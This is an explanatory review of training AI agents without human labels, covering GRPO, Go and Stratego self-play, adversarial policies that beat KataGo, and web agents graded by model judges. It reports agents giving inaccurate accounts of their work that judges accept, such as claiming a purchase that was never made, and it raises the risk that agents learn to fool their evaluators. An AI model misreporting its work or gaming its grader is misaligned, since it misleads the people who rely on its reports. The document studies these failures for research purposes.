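# Training AI Agents Without Human Labels or Demonstrations: What It Requires and Where It Fails

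## Which human inputs go into training an agent, and which can be removed

An AI agent is a model that acts over several steps in an environment, such as a web browser, a computer desktop or a sandbox where it can run code. It observes the state of the environment, chooses an action, observes the result, and repeats this until it finishes the task or runs out of steps. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, counts a language model as an agent when it runs in a loop with tools and memory, but not when it answers once.

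People have usually supplied most of what it takes to train an AI agent. They show the model how to do a task, write more tasks for it to practise on, and grade what it does. Researchers have been replacing these contributions one by one with programs, other models, or the agent itself. Some of the resulting agents improve well past their starting point, while others get worse even as their training scores keep rising. The outcome seems to depend a good deal on which human contribution researchers removed and what they replaced it with.

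### How an agent learns

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. If the agent runs on a language model, the policy is the model, which assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text given everything the agent has seen so far. Some of that text is commands, such as a click or a line of code. Training changes these probabilities by adjusting the model's weights. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task by the current policy.

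The simplest way to train a policy is imitation. People record demonstrations, which are pairs of a state s and the action a that an expert took there, and training minimises

L = −Σ log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action. The loss falls as the policy comes to agree with the expert. As Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, point out, an agent trained this way never sees what happens when it does something else. Once it slips into a state that no demonstrator visited, its errors compound, and it has had no practice at recovering.

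In reinforcement learning, the agent makes its own attempts, called rollouts. An evaluator gives each rollout a number, the reward, and training makes the actions in high-reward rollouts more likely. The evaluator can be a person, or it can be automated, either as a program that runs tests or as another model that reads the record of the rollout.

An evaluator can reward a failed attempt (a false positive) or give no reward for a successful one (a false negative). Zhang and colleagues describe a web form that appears to go through, although nothing on the page shows whether the agent filled in each field correctly. An evaluator that checks only for the confirmation page would reward a booking for the wrong day. A false negative occurs when, for example, a rule accepts only "0.5" and the agent writes "1/2".

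### Eight attempts at one task

Many of the systems that train agents without human grades use group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. A bare reward is hard to learn from, because a score of 1 means little on an easy task and a great deal on a hard one. The older standard method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second model, often about as large as the policy, to estimate how well the policy should be expected to do. GRPO dispenses with that model. It samples several rollouts of the same task and uses their average as the yardstick. For a group with rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, the advantage of rollout i is

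Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where std is the standard deviation within the group. Every token (a word or part of a word) in the rollout receives the same advantage. Training then maximises the average, over all rollouts and tokens, of

min( ρ·Aᵢ , clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·Aᵢ ) − β·KL

Here ρ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the rollout. Clipping removes the incentive to push ρ far from 1 in a single update. KL measures how far the policy has moved from a reference copy of the model, and β controls the strength of the penalty for moving away from it.

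Suppose the agent tries a task eight times, with reward 1 for success and 0 for failure, and succeeds twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. The update makes the agent's actions in the two successes more likely and its actions in the six failures less likely, though each failure has a smaller effect than each success.

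If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. As *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes, only the KL term then changes the weights, so the agent learns nothing about the task from that group. If the attempts are independent and the policy succeeds with probability p, this happens with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸, which is under 1% at p = 0.5 and about 66% at p = 0.05 or p = 0.95.

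Wasted groups are common. In *MR-IQA-2* (2026), which trains a model to judge image quality, 3,282 of 20,832 groups (15.75%) had identical rewards. Dynamic sampling from *DAPO* (2025), as *State2State* (2026) describes it, draws extra groups and keeps only those with mixed outcomes. In the image-quality work, this removed all the wasted groups and slightly improved accuracy, but it took 1.866 times as many rollouts and about 40% more training time, and the developers went back to plain GRPO. Wasted groups also become more common as training succeeds, which *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) attributes to the rising share of tasks that the policy solves every time. A fixed list of tasks therefore becomes less useful, and the agent needs new ones near the limit of its ability.

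Under this formula, a single grading error can also distort training. If all eight attempts fail but the evaluator mistakenly passes one, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, which is higher than that of either genuine success above.

### Where people enter

People contribute to this process at eight points, and they are easy to overlook once the training run itself is automatic.

| Input | What people supply | In supervision-free training |
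|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | The writing from which the starting model learned language, facts and much of its skill | Stays |
| Demonstrations | Expert actions for the agent to copy | Out |
| Tasks | The instructions or problems the agent practises on | Often out: a program or a model writes them |
| Labels and preferences | A correct answer, a grade for an attempt, or a choice between two attempts | Out |
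| Evaluator | The rules, the tests or the judging model | People may build it, but it runs without them |
| Environment | The website, desktop or sandbox, with its limits and its way of resetting | Usually stays |
| Held-out test | Problems with trusted answers, kept apart from training, that measure real progress | Stays, outside the loop |
| Decision to stop | The choice of when to end training and which version to keep | Usually stays |

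The row for labels includes correct answers written by people, even when a program does the scoring. A program can score a million answers to math problems without anyone reading them, but if it relies on a person's answer to each problem, someone must write a new answer for every new problem. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) therefore still classes such training as human supervision of each instance. The same applies to code when a person writes the tests for each exercise.

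### Why developers want people out of the loop

Cost is the most obvious reason to remove human input. According to *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), training Meta's Llama 2 chat models took nearly 30,000 human demonstrations and 3 million human preference judgments. Grading agents costs more, since a grader may have to follow a long chain of clicks or commands to check the work.

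Hard tasks are also scarce. An agent trained with GRPO learns most from tasks it sometimes solves, and as it improves, only specialists can write and answer such tasks.

When a task is hard enough, people can't grade it reliably. Wen and colleagues tested this with pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, where the task was to pick the man's. Five human annotators were right about 60% of the time. A language model reached 80% when it learned from the true labels, but not when it was prompted with the annotators' labels. The task is narrow, and the researchers could measure the gap only because the bloggers had reported their own gender. The result shows that human labels can limit a model's accuracy, but not that a model's own labels are reliable when nobody knows the answer.

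### What "supervision-free" means

A training run is supervision-free if it uses no human labels, grades or demonstrations. People may still have built the environment, the starting model or the evaluator. They may also have written the tasks, because a run can use human-written questions without human-written answers.

Yang and colleagues also distinguish the source of the rewards from the source of the experience, and they arrange training methods on a ladder of five levels. At L0 a person supplies the answer or judgment for each training instance. At L1 a reusable evaluator applies human criteria to many attempts. At L2 the reward comes mainly from the model's confidence, agreement among its answers, an available reference text, or what happens in the environment. At L3 the tasks or environments also arise during learning. L4 is an ideal in which tasks, rewards and policy develop together,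 while people set the aims and safety limits and carry out audits. They write that the ladder "does not imply the absence of human-originated objectives, data, tools, or environments".

Whether a method counts as unsupervised depends on how much of the training pipeline one considers. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats methods that make a model's answers agree with one another as unsupervised on their own, but semi-supervised as part of the full pipeline. In nearly all the work that Chen and colleagues surveyed, a person still audits the outcome, even when the training signal is automatic.

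Most systems that also do without human-written tasks use some form of proposer-solver loop. A proposer writes tasks, and a filter called the data gate discards those that are broken or otherwise unsuitable. A solver attempts each remaining task several times, the evaluator scores the attempts, and an algorithm such as GRPO updates the solver. In many systems the proposer also learns, earning reward for tasks that are hard but not impossible for the solver. One model often plays both roles. The tasks then change along with the solver, and this changing distribution of tasks serves as the curriculum.

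In the training loop, one component replaces the human who writes tasks and another replaces the human who grades attempts, and either can fail while the other works. Systems grade attempts in very different ways. Absolute Zero, which trains on coding problems, runs the code, while the web agent system PAE uses a vision-language model as the judge. Yang and colleagues warn that generated tasks can be invalid, too easy or too hard, and that self-play, in which a model trains on tasks or against opponents it creates, can stay within a narrow range of experience.

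### Three cases near the boundary

Early Experience, a method from Zhang and colleagues at Meta and Ohio State University, uses no rewards, unlike most reinforcement learning, but it still requires expert demonstrations. At each state the expert visited, the current policy proposes several other actions, and the environment executes them and returns the resulting states. One variant, implicit world modeling, trains the model to predict those states and then to imitate the expert. In the other, self-reflection, the model explains why the expert's action was better than an alternative, given the outcomes of both, and is trained on the explanation together with the expert's action.

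Both variants beat plain imitation in all eight test environments. On the shopping benchmark WebShop, world modeling raised a small Llama model's success rate from 41.8% to 60.2%. On a travel-planning benchmark, self-reflection raised another's from 17.2% to 32.2%. Early Experience also beat imitation of the full set of WebShop demonstrations using only an eighth of them. But exploration starts only from states the expert chose, and expert actions are still the target at the end. Early Experience therefore needs fewer demonstrations but still depends on them, so it falls outside the definition. Zhang and colleagues also ran GRPO on the raw model, without first training it on demonstrations, in three environments that supply rewards. This did worst in all three, and training was unstable. That is some evidence that small models benefit from demonstrations, though it comes from only three environments.

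Evaluators that learned from human preferences are harder to classify. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices and then scores new attempts. If people made those comparisons for the training run in question, calling the run supervision-free would make the term meaningless, even though no one grades during the final stage. If a developer instead uses a finished general-purpose model to judge rollouts, the run meets the definition because it adds no new human labels, but the judge may carry over human preferences, with their blind spots, from its own training. Yang and colleagues would put such a judge at L1. A fixed judge can also become outdated. *DeepSeekMath* raises the possibility that an old reward model is no longer adequate once the policy has changed, and tries retraining it on the policy's recent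 outputs, mixed with 10% older data. If such retraining requires new human comparisons, it reintroduces human supervision.

Internal Coherence Maximization, which Wen and colleagues developed at the AI company Anthropic with outside collaborators, removes the comparisons as well. It takes existing questions and has a pretrained model supply the labels, by searching for the set of labels D with the highest score

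U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D)

P(D) sums the log-probability that the model gives to each label after seeing all the others. I(D) counts contradictions, and α sets the relative weight of the two terms. Suppose the four claims to label are that lying is more harmless than honesty, that hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. Avoiding contradictions requires labelling one claim in each pair true and the other false. Given the model's existing concept of harmlessness, P(D) is then higher when honesty and correct code are marked as the harmless options, because each of those labels makes the other more predictable. The search begins with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time. It resolves contradictions as they arise, keeps changes that raise the score, and occasionally accepts one that lowers it.

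On a test of common misconceptions, a model fine-tuned on these labels scored 90.9%, compared with 92.0% with the true labels. On judging which of two answers is more helpful and harmless, it scored 68.0%, compared with 65.5% with ordinary human labels. Wen and colleagues then used a reward model built this way to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched a version trained on production-grade human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. The grading was done by the production reward model for Claude 4 Opus.

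This meets the definition of supervision-free training, although it trained a chat assistant and not yet an agent that acts over many steps. It also still relies on substantial human input. In an earlier version of the experiment, Wen and colleagues drew nearly 400,000 examples from the preference data behind the released Claude 3.5 Haiku and replaced only the labels. Anthropic acknowledges that the method still needs human input such as a task description. The method also finds only concepts that are already prominent in the model. For example, it did no better than chance when the researchers secretly preferred poems that mention the sun.

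The held-out test and the decision to stop are the hardest human inputs to remove. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran the published code on the helpfulness data. Label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. Stopping at the peak would have required true labels, because nothing else shows where it is.

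In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) looked for conditions that make label-free methods fail. They did not test Internal Coherence Maximization, but they included a related method that needs less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy. When a prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When the prompt asked whether political statements were true, nearly all the methods gave labels that matched the speaker's political leaning more closely than the facts. The researchers could detect these failures only because they had the correct answers. They warn that on work no one can check, the same failure could go unnoticed until it does serious harm.

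## Board games: self-play with exact rules

A short program can determine who won a board game, so the results of play are easy to check. Some of the best-known successes of training without human supervision have come from board games. AlphaGo, a Go program from the AI company DeepMind, learned partly from records of human games before it beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned Go entirely through self-play. AlphaZero (2018) used nearly the same procedure to learn chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go.

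### How AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned

Both programs use a neural network that takes a board position s and outputs a policy and a value. The policy π(a | s) gives a probability for each move a. The value v estimates the result for the player to move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The network's weights start out random, so the programs initially play at random.

Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations of the game. Each pass of the search starts from the current position and follows a line of play, choosing at every step the move with the highest

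Q(a) + c·π(a | s)·√N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average value of the positions the search has reached through move a, n(a) is the number of times it has tried that move, N is the total number of tries for all moves from that position, and c sets the balance between the two terms. The second term favours moves with a high probability under the policy but few tries so far. When a pass reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the search includes this estimate in the average for every move along the path. After many passes, the program picks its move according to how often the search tried each one.

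At the end of the game, the rules give the result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network on positions from finished games to reduce

L = (z − v)² − Σ q(a) log π(a | s)

where q(a) is the share of the search's tries that went to move a. (The full version adds a small penalty on large weights.) The first term pulls the value estimate towards the actual result. The second has the same form as the loss for imitating a human expert, with the program's own search in the expert's place. Suppose the policy gives a move a probability of 10%, but the search spends 60% of its tries on it because the positions that follow look good. The update moves the 10% towards 60%, and the next search starts from a better policy.

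In this loop, the result z is the training signal that comes from the game itself. Without it, the network would only learn to match a search that relies on the network's own estimates.

### What made it possible

The reward is exact, with no false positives or false negatives. Go programs, for example, commonly train under the Tromp-Taylor rules, a formal version of the scoring rules that a computer can apply to any final position.

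The simulator is also exact and takes little compute to run. A program can copy a position, try a move, undo it and start again millions of times, and the game it practises is exactly the game it will later play. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) presents a simulator for the online strategy game Generals.io that runs over 40 million frames per second on one GPU. The researchers trained an agent on wins and losses alone, for seven days on four GPUs, and it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

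Self-play also supplies an opponent at the learner's own level. A beginner who plays only champions loses every game and learns little, just as an agent learns little from a task it always fails. A program that plays a copy of itself wins about half the time. The copy improves along with the program, so the games get harder without anyone having to design a curriculum. Self-play needs no data gate either, since any position that legal moves can reach is a valid problem.

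People still supply the rules, the network design and the search method, and they decide when to stop training. Some programs are given more human knowledge. KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned by AlphaZero-style self-play, has hand-built input features, including one that marks stones an opponent can capture in a "ladder", a common chasing sequence. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that such features and other design changes made KataGo several orders of magnitude more efficient to train than earlier programs.

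### Ataraxos and hidden information

Unlike Go and chess, where both players see the whole board, Stratego hides information. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and a piece's rank stays hidden from the opponent until it fights an enemy piece. Games can last 2,000 moves. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which introduced DeepMind's program DeepNash, puts the game tree at about 10⁵³⁵ nodes, or 10¹⁷⁵ times as many as in Go.

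Hidden pieces are a problem for an AlphaZero-style search because it needs the full current position before it can try out continuations. Poker programs can keep a probability for every hand the opponent might hold because two-player Texas hold'em has only 1,326 possible pairs of cards. Stratego has about 10³³ starting arrangements, according to chrisg777's (2025) notes on a lecture by Samuel Sokota, which have the same title as his paper, *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*.

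Hidden information can also make self-play cycle through the same strategies. If one copy of the program bluffs often, the other learns to call the bluffs. Bluffing then stops working, so both copies drop it and gradually become less likely to call bluffs, until bluffing works again.

DeepNash reached expert level without search during play. The Decoder's *Deepmind's new game AI is set to be a game changer* reported that it trained on around 5.5 billion self-play games. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reported that it ranked third among players on the Gravon gaming site.

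Ataraxos (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, November 2025) went well beyond this. One of its networks sets up the pieces and another chooses the moves, and both learned from wins and losses in self-play. To reduce the cycling, the developers allowed large changes to the strategy early in training and only small ones later. They also trained a belief network to guess the opponent's hidden pieces from how those pieces have moved. Training this network needs no human labels because the simulator holds the true identity of every piece during self-play. During a match, Ataraxos samples plausible arrangements of the hidden pieces, plays each candidate move forward a few steps in each arrangement, and compares the moves by their average estimated results.

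Ataraxos played 163 million training games, about 34 times fewer than DeepNash. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, reports that it needed 16 GPUs for a week, plus four GPUs for four days to train the belief network, which adds up to 128 GPU-days. Sokota and colleagues put the cost at a few thousand dollars and estimate that DeepNash's training would have cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices. Much of the saving came from a simulator that plays millions of moves per second on GPUs.

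Over three weeks, Ataraxos played 20 online games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time Stratego world champion, winning 15, drawing four and losing one. This score appears in chrisg777's lecture notes from November 2025. The press reported the match in October 2026, after Nature published the research. According to InternetUA's *ШІ Ataraxos переміг багаторазового чемпіона світу зі Stratego* (2026), Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against players who challenged it at the 2025 world championship.

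According to the developers' match archive, Ataraxos played a fixed strategy, so Niemeijer could look for weaknesses from one game to the next. Losing only once under those conditions is impressive. Still, 20 games against one person are a weak search for blind spots compared with the searches researchers have run on Go programs.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

Wang and colleagues trained programs solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. These adversaries could only place stones or pass, like any other player. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights, and KataGo did not change during the attack.

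The training resembled AlphaZero's, except that the adversary played against KataGo instead of a copy of itself. The adversary learned only from its own turns, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. Its search used KataGo's network to generate KataGo's replies. An adversary with random weights loses almost every game to a strong program, so the researchers started with early versions of KataGo. As the adversary's win rate rose, they moved on to later versions, and then to versions that searched more.

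The first adversary was trained with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, so the game ended while the adversary was ahead under the Tromp-Taylor rules. KataGo had surrounded most of the board, but a few stray adversary stones cancelled its points there. Human players would normally agree to remove such hopeless stones before counting, so this result may seem like a quirk of scoring. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the adversary lost its next 1,000 games.

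Wang and colleagues repeated the attack against the protected version of KataGo and found a more serious weakness. The new "cyclic" adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often falls sharply only one move before the capture. The adversary won all 1,048 games when the protected KataGo played without search. It still won 95.7% of games when KataGo made 4,096 search passes per move, which they estimate makes KataGo much stronger than the best humans.

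The cyclic adversary loses to human amateurs, but its strategy is simple enough for people to copy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Other players have since used the strategy against several other leading Go programs.

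### Why self-play missed it

In theory, an idealised form of self-play reaches a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can exploit. A strategy's exploitability is how much better its best possible opponent does against it than against perfect play. If both sides play perfectly and take each colour equally often, each wins 50% of games. The cyclic adversary won 97.3% of games against KataGo without the passing rule at 4,096 search passes per move, so KataGo's exploitability at that setting was at least 47 percentage points, out of a possible 50.

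The likely explanation lies in which positions the training covered. Self-play reduces the average error

Σ d(s)·e(s)

where d(s) is how often position s comes up in games between copies of the program and e(s) is the network's error there. A large error in a position that almost never comes up costs almost nothing in training. Both copies also share the same blind spot. If neither can see that a ring-shaped group is in danger, neither attacks it, and the mistake goes unpunished. An outside opponent can steer every game towards exactly those positions.

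Self-play removes many weaknesses. Wang and colleagues note that it will usually have found the easy exploits already. To their knowledge, nobody had exploited this one before, though KataGo had been in wide public use since 2019. They also caution that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable. KataGo isn't the only program with this kind of weakness. Timbers and colleagues, whom they cite, trained an opponent that won 90% of games against a replica of AlphaZero playing Go without search, and 65% when the replica made 800 search passes per move.

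### Attempts at defence

More search makes KataGo harder to beat. The cyclic adversary's win rate fell to 72% over 50 games when KataGo made ten million search passes per move, but that much search takes more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that 0.08% of self-play games started from positions where the cyclic attack was already under way. This worked against the original adversary, but the adversary began to win again after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved networks. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes two more rounds, the last of which came after KataGo's developers had added positions from newer attacks to the training games.

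| KataGo version | Cyclic adversary | KataGo's search passes per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before training on cyclic positions | Original | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| May 2023, trained on cyclic positions | Original | 32 | 0 of 50 |
| May 2023, trained on cyclic positions | Trained further | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, with more such training | Trained further | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, with positions from newer attacks | Trained further | 65,536 | 56% |

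The later adversaries win less often against the defended KataGo than the original did against the undefended version, and Wang and colleagues found that each gain in win rate took more computing power. They think it plausible that much more training of this kind could make KataGo impractical to exploit because of the computing power required. So far, though, KataGo has learned in each round to handle the attacks it has seen, and then a variation has beaten it. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, which may work better but takes more computing power.

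### What websites and desktops lack

KataGo's reward was correct in every game, but its curriculum still left out important positions. An agent that trains on a website or desktop has the same coverage problem and lacks most of the advantages of a board game.

No rule determines whether an agent has booked the right flight, and a confirmation page doesn't prove that it has. Live websites are slow and change without notice, and a developer usually can't copy one or return it to an earlier state. An agent can't try a purchase and then undo it the way a Go program can undo a move.

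A website doesn't provide an opponent of matching strength either, so a person or a model has to write the tasks, and a model's tasks can be impossible or too easy. In Absolute Zero, a model sets its own coding problems. Running the code still gives an exact check, but nothing guarantees that the problems will be varied or suitably hard. On the open web, it is also uncertain whether a check will be correct.

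## Web agents that set their own tasks and are graded by a vision-language model

A web agent can train without an exact rule for success if a second model judges from the result whether the agent completed the task. *Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE)*, released by Zhou, Yang and colleagues in December 2024, was an early full system of this kind. One model writes the tasks, the agent attempts them in a real browser, and a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, grades the attempts.

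The system relies on models being better at judging an outcome than at producing it. An agent adding a particular product to a shopping cart has to find the search bar, choose the right result and press the right button, and a mistake at any step can spoil the attempt. A model only needs a screenshot of the cart to check whether the agent succeeded. Models also know enough about what people do on popular websites to suggest realistic tasks that they could not carry out.

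### How PAE works

For a well-known website, the proposer receives little more than the site's name. It is prompted to write 25 tasks at a time. Each should take three to seven steps, require no sign-in, and leave enough evidence in the last three screenshots to show whether the agent succeeded. In the main experiments, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet wrote all 100,000 tasks for the live websites before reinforcement learning began, so the tasks did not adapt as the agent improved.

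The agent is LLaVA-1.6, an open vision-language model with 7 or 34 billion parameters. At each step, it sees a screenshot with a number on every element it can use. It writes its reasoning and then an action, such as clicking element 17. It has at most ten steps but can finish earlier by submitting an answer.

The evaluator, also Claude 3 Sonnet in the main experiments, receives the task, the agent's answer and the last three screenshots, and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. Its prompt includes a warning that the agent is likely to make up answers and an instruction to reject any claim that the screenshots do not support.

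Training then minimises

L = −Σ R(τ) Σ log π(a | s, task)

where R(τ) is the verdict on rollout τ, and the inner sum covers every step of that rollout, with the agent's written reasoning counted as part of the action a. This is the loss for imitating an expert, with the agent's own approved attempts in the expert's place. Failed attempts drop out of the sum, so the agent never learns directly to avoid what it did in them, as it would under GRPO. An attempt that the evaluator approves by mistake counts as much as a real success. If the agent never succeeds, it has nothing to imitate.

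### What the agent gained

Zhou and colleagues tested the agent on two sets of tasks that the proposer had not written. The first was 557 tasks from WebVoyager on 13 live websites, including Amazon and GitHub. The second was WebArena Easy, which has 208 tasks on private copies of a map site, a forum and a shop, and uses programs to check the results. The researchers also wrote 500 tasks, with Claude's help, for 85 websites the agent had not practised on.

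| Agent | Proposer and evaluator | WebVoyager | WebArena Easy | 85 other sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before practice | None | 14.9% | 18.0% | 9.1% |
| 7B, after practice | Claude 3 Sonnet | 22.3% | 24.6% | 16.3% |
| 7B, after practice | Qwen2VL-72B | 23.6% | 26.0% | 15.9% |
| 7B, after practice | Qwen2VL-7B | 21.7% | 23.1% | 13.7% |
| 34B, before practice | None | 22.2% | Not tested | 16.1% |
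| 34B, after practice | Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.0% | Not tested | 21.4% |

Claude 3 Sonnet graded the WebVoyager tests and also supplied the rewards in the main runs, so if the agent had learned to fool it, the test score would have risen too. The WebArena Easy scores are better evidence because they come from programs, and they improved by a similar amount. These programs can also be wrong, which is one reason the researchers rewrote the forum and shop tasks. On the original, harder versions, about half of the starting agent's apparent successes were guesses of "no" or "N/A" on impossible tasks.

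The 85 other sites may not have been entirely new to the agent. Before it began to practise, it had learned from demonstrations on 85 websites, which appear to be the same sites because the paper refers to the same appendix for both lists. The rise from 9.1% to 16.3% is still evidence that practice on some websites helps on others, because the starting agent had seen the same demonstrations.

Writing out its reasoning helped the agent transfer what it had learned to tasks written by people. A version that produced only actions also improved on the proposed tasks but did significantly worse on the human-written ones. The 7B agent's rate of errors from giving answers that the screenshots did not support also fell, from 37% to 23%.

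### Learning from a judge that cannot do the task

When Qwen2VL-7B acted as the agent, it completed 7.5% of WebArena Easy tasks, while LLaVA completed 18.0% before practice. With Qwen proposing tasks and evaluating attempts, practice raised LLaVA's score to 23.1%. On WebVoyager, Qwen completed 1.4% of tasks, and practice with Qwen in the same roles raised LLaVA's score from 14.9% to 21.7%. LLaVA can't have improved by copying Qwen's skill at using websites, because Qwen had little of it.

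A simple calculation shows why a weak judge can be enough. Suppose the agent succeeds at a fraction p of its tasks, and the judge approves a fraction t of the successes and a fraction f of the failures. The share of real successes among the approved attempts is

p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

The share of real successes among the approved attempts is higher than the agent's success rate, p, whenever the judge approves a larger share of successes, t, than of failures, f. If p is 18%, a poor judge that approves 70% of successes and 30% of failures would produce a training set with 34% real successes. The agent would then imitate attempts that are, on average, better than its usual ones.

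The Qwen experiments are good evidence for the gap between judging and acting, but they started with an agent that already had some skill, so they don't show that a weak model can teach itself from nothing. Zhou and colleagues also say in their limitations section that they had to use commercial models as evaluators because open models were too unreliable, which is hard to reconcile with their own results for Qwen.

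### Three kinds of evaluator

PAE's evaluator judges only the outcome. Zhou and colleagues compared it with two alternatives, both also based on Claude 3 Sonnet.

A step evaluator judges whether each action brings the agent closer to its goal. The agent then imitates every approved step, including steps from failed attempts. This training made the agent perform worse than it did before practice. The evaluator approved too many steps, perhaps because it is harder to tell whether a click was useful than whether a task is complete.

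A function evaluator uses a short program to check each task, for example by comparing the final web address with the correct one. Claude wrote these programs after seeing three examples. It often made up the criterion for success, such as a web address that did not exist, so no attempt could pass and most tasks became impossible to learn from. The agent trained with the function evaluator did worse than the one trained with the outcome evaluator.

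Of the two alternatives, one approved bad actions and the other rejected good attempts. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* that false positives reinforce the wrong behaviour, while false negatives mainly slow learning. The comparison tested one version of each design with a 2024 model, so it doesn't rule out step-by-step judging in general. It does show that a reward from running code isn't grounded if a model invented what the code checks.

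### What people and stronger models still supplied

LLaVA-7B initially scored 0% on both benchmarks, so Zhou and colleagues trained it on 11,220 attempts by Claude 3 Sonnet before practice began. They used all of them, although the evaluator rated only 25% successful. For WebArena, they added 3,000 Claude attempts from each of the three sites. This training raised the 7B agent's scores to 14.9% and 18.0%, the starting points for practice. On WebVoyager, these demonstrations added about twice as many percentage points as practice did.

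People chose the websites, wrote the prompts and supplied example tasks, including three in the map site's prompt to set the right difficulty. The proposer still generated many tasks that the map site could not support, such as finding a cinema's current showtimes on OpenStreetMap, and PAE has no filter to remove them. In one experiment, the researchers added ten screenshots per site from their own browsing, and the 7B agent's success rate on the map tasks rose from 19.5% to 21.7%.

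PAE's practice stage meets the definition of supervision-free training, but a stronger commercial model supplied the agent's starting skill and, in the main experiments, its tasks and rewards.

### WebRL: new tasks from failed ones

A month before PAE, *WebRL* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) described a system that adjusts its tasks as the agent learns. After each training phase, a model writes variations on the tasks the agent has failed. A second network, the critic, estimates the agent's chance of success from the task and the first page, and the system keeps only tasks with estimates between 0.05 and 0.75. GPT-4o then removes tasks that the websites can't support.

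The agent learns from its new attempts and from old successes of moderate difficulty. A penalty on large changes to the policy also helps it retain what it learned in earlier phases. Without the old successes, performance got worse over time. With only the first phase's tasks, the agent kept improving, but more slowly and to a lower level.

WebRL raised an 8B Llama model's success rate from 4.8% to 42.4% on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on five websites. Training the model only to imitate human demonstrations had brought it to 20.6%. The agent practised on the same five sites, so these results show that it improved on new tasks, but not that its skills transfer to new websites.

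WebRL required more human work than PAE. People provided the demonstrations for the starting agent and the reward functions that labelled attempts for training the judge. They also reviewed generated tasks to identify impossible ones, and used their findings to write GPT-4o's instructions. WebRL's tasks are partly self-generated, but the human demonstrations put it outside the definition of supervision-free training. The extra work produced an 8B judge that agreed with the benchmark's reward functions 80.8% of the time, compared with 71–73% for three judges based on GPT-4.

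### How accurate are the judges?

Zhou and colleagues asked five PhD students to grade 200 attempts by each agent in the comparison. The students disagreed with PAE's evaluator on 8.6% of attempts. But the success rates calculated from the students' grades and the evaluator's differed by only 1.7 percentage points on average, so the evaluator's false positives and false negatives must have largely cancelled out.

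That error rate is good enough for comparing agents, but less reassuring for training. Suppose an agent succeeds in 15 of 100 attempts, and the judge makes 8.6 errors, half of them rejecting successes and half approving failures. The judge then approves about 10.7 successes and 4.3 failures, so about 29% of the attempts the agent imitates are failures. PAE's figure is an average across agents of very different ability, so the share for its starting agent may have been higher or lower.

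A larger study, *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), collected 1,302 attempts by four models on five benchmarks and had an expert grade each attempt. None of the 12 model judges it tested had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the attempts each judge approved were failures. Two experts who graded the same subset agreed 89.3% of the time.

The judges often accepted the agent's own account of what it had done. In one case, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent found the cereal and stopped after adding it to the cart, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. In another, the agent opened the second product in the first row of a page instead of the second row. It described this choice as correct, and the judge accepted that.

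The benchmarks' own rule-based checks had higher precision (83.8%) but recognised only 55.9% of the successes. One rule required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence containing it. A developer who replaces a model judge with rules may therefore get fewer false positives but many more false negatives.

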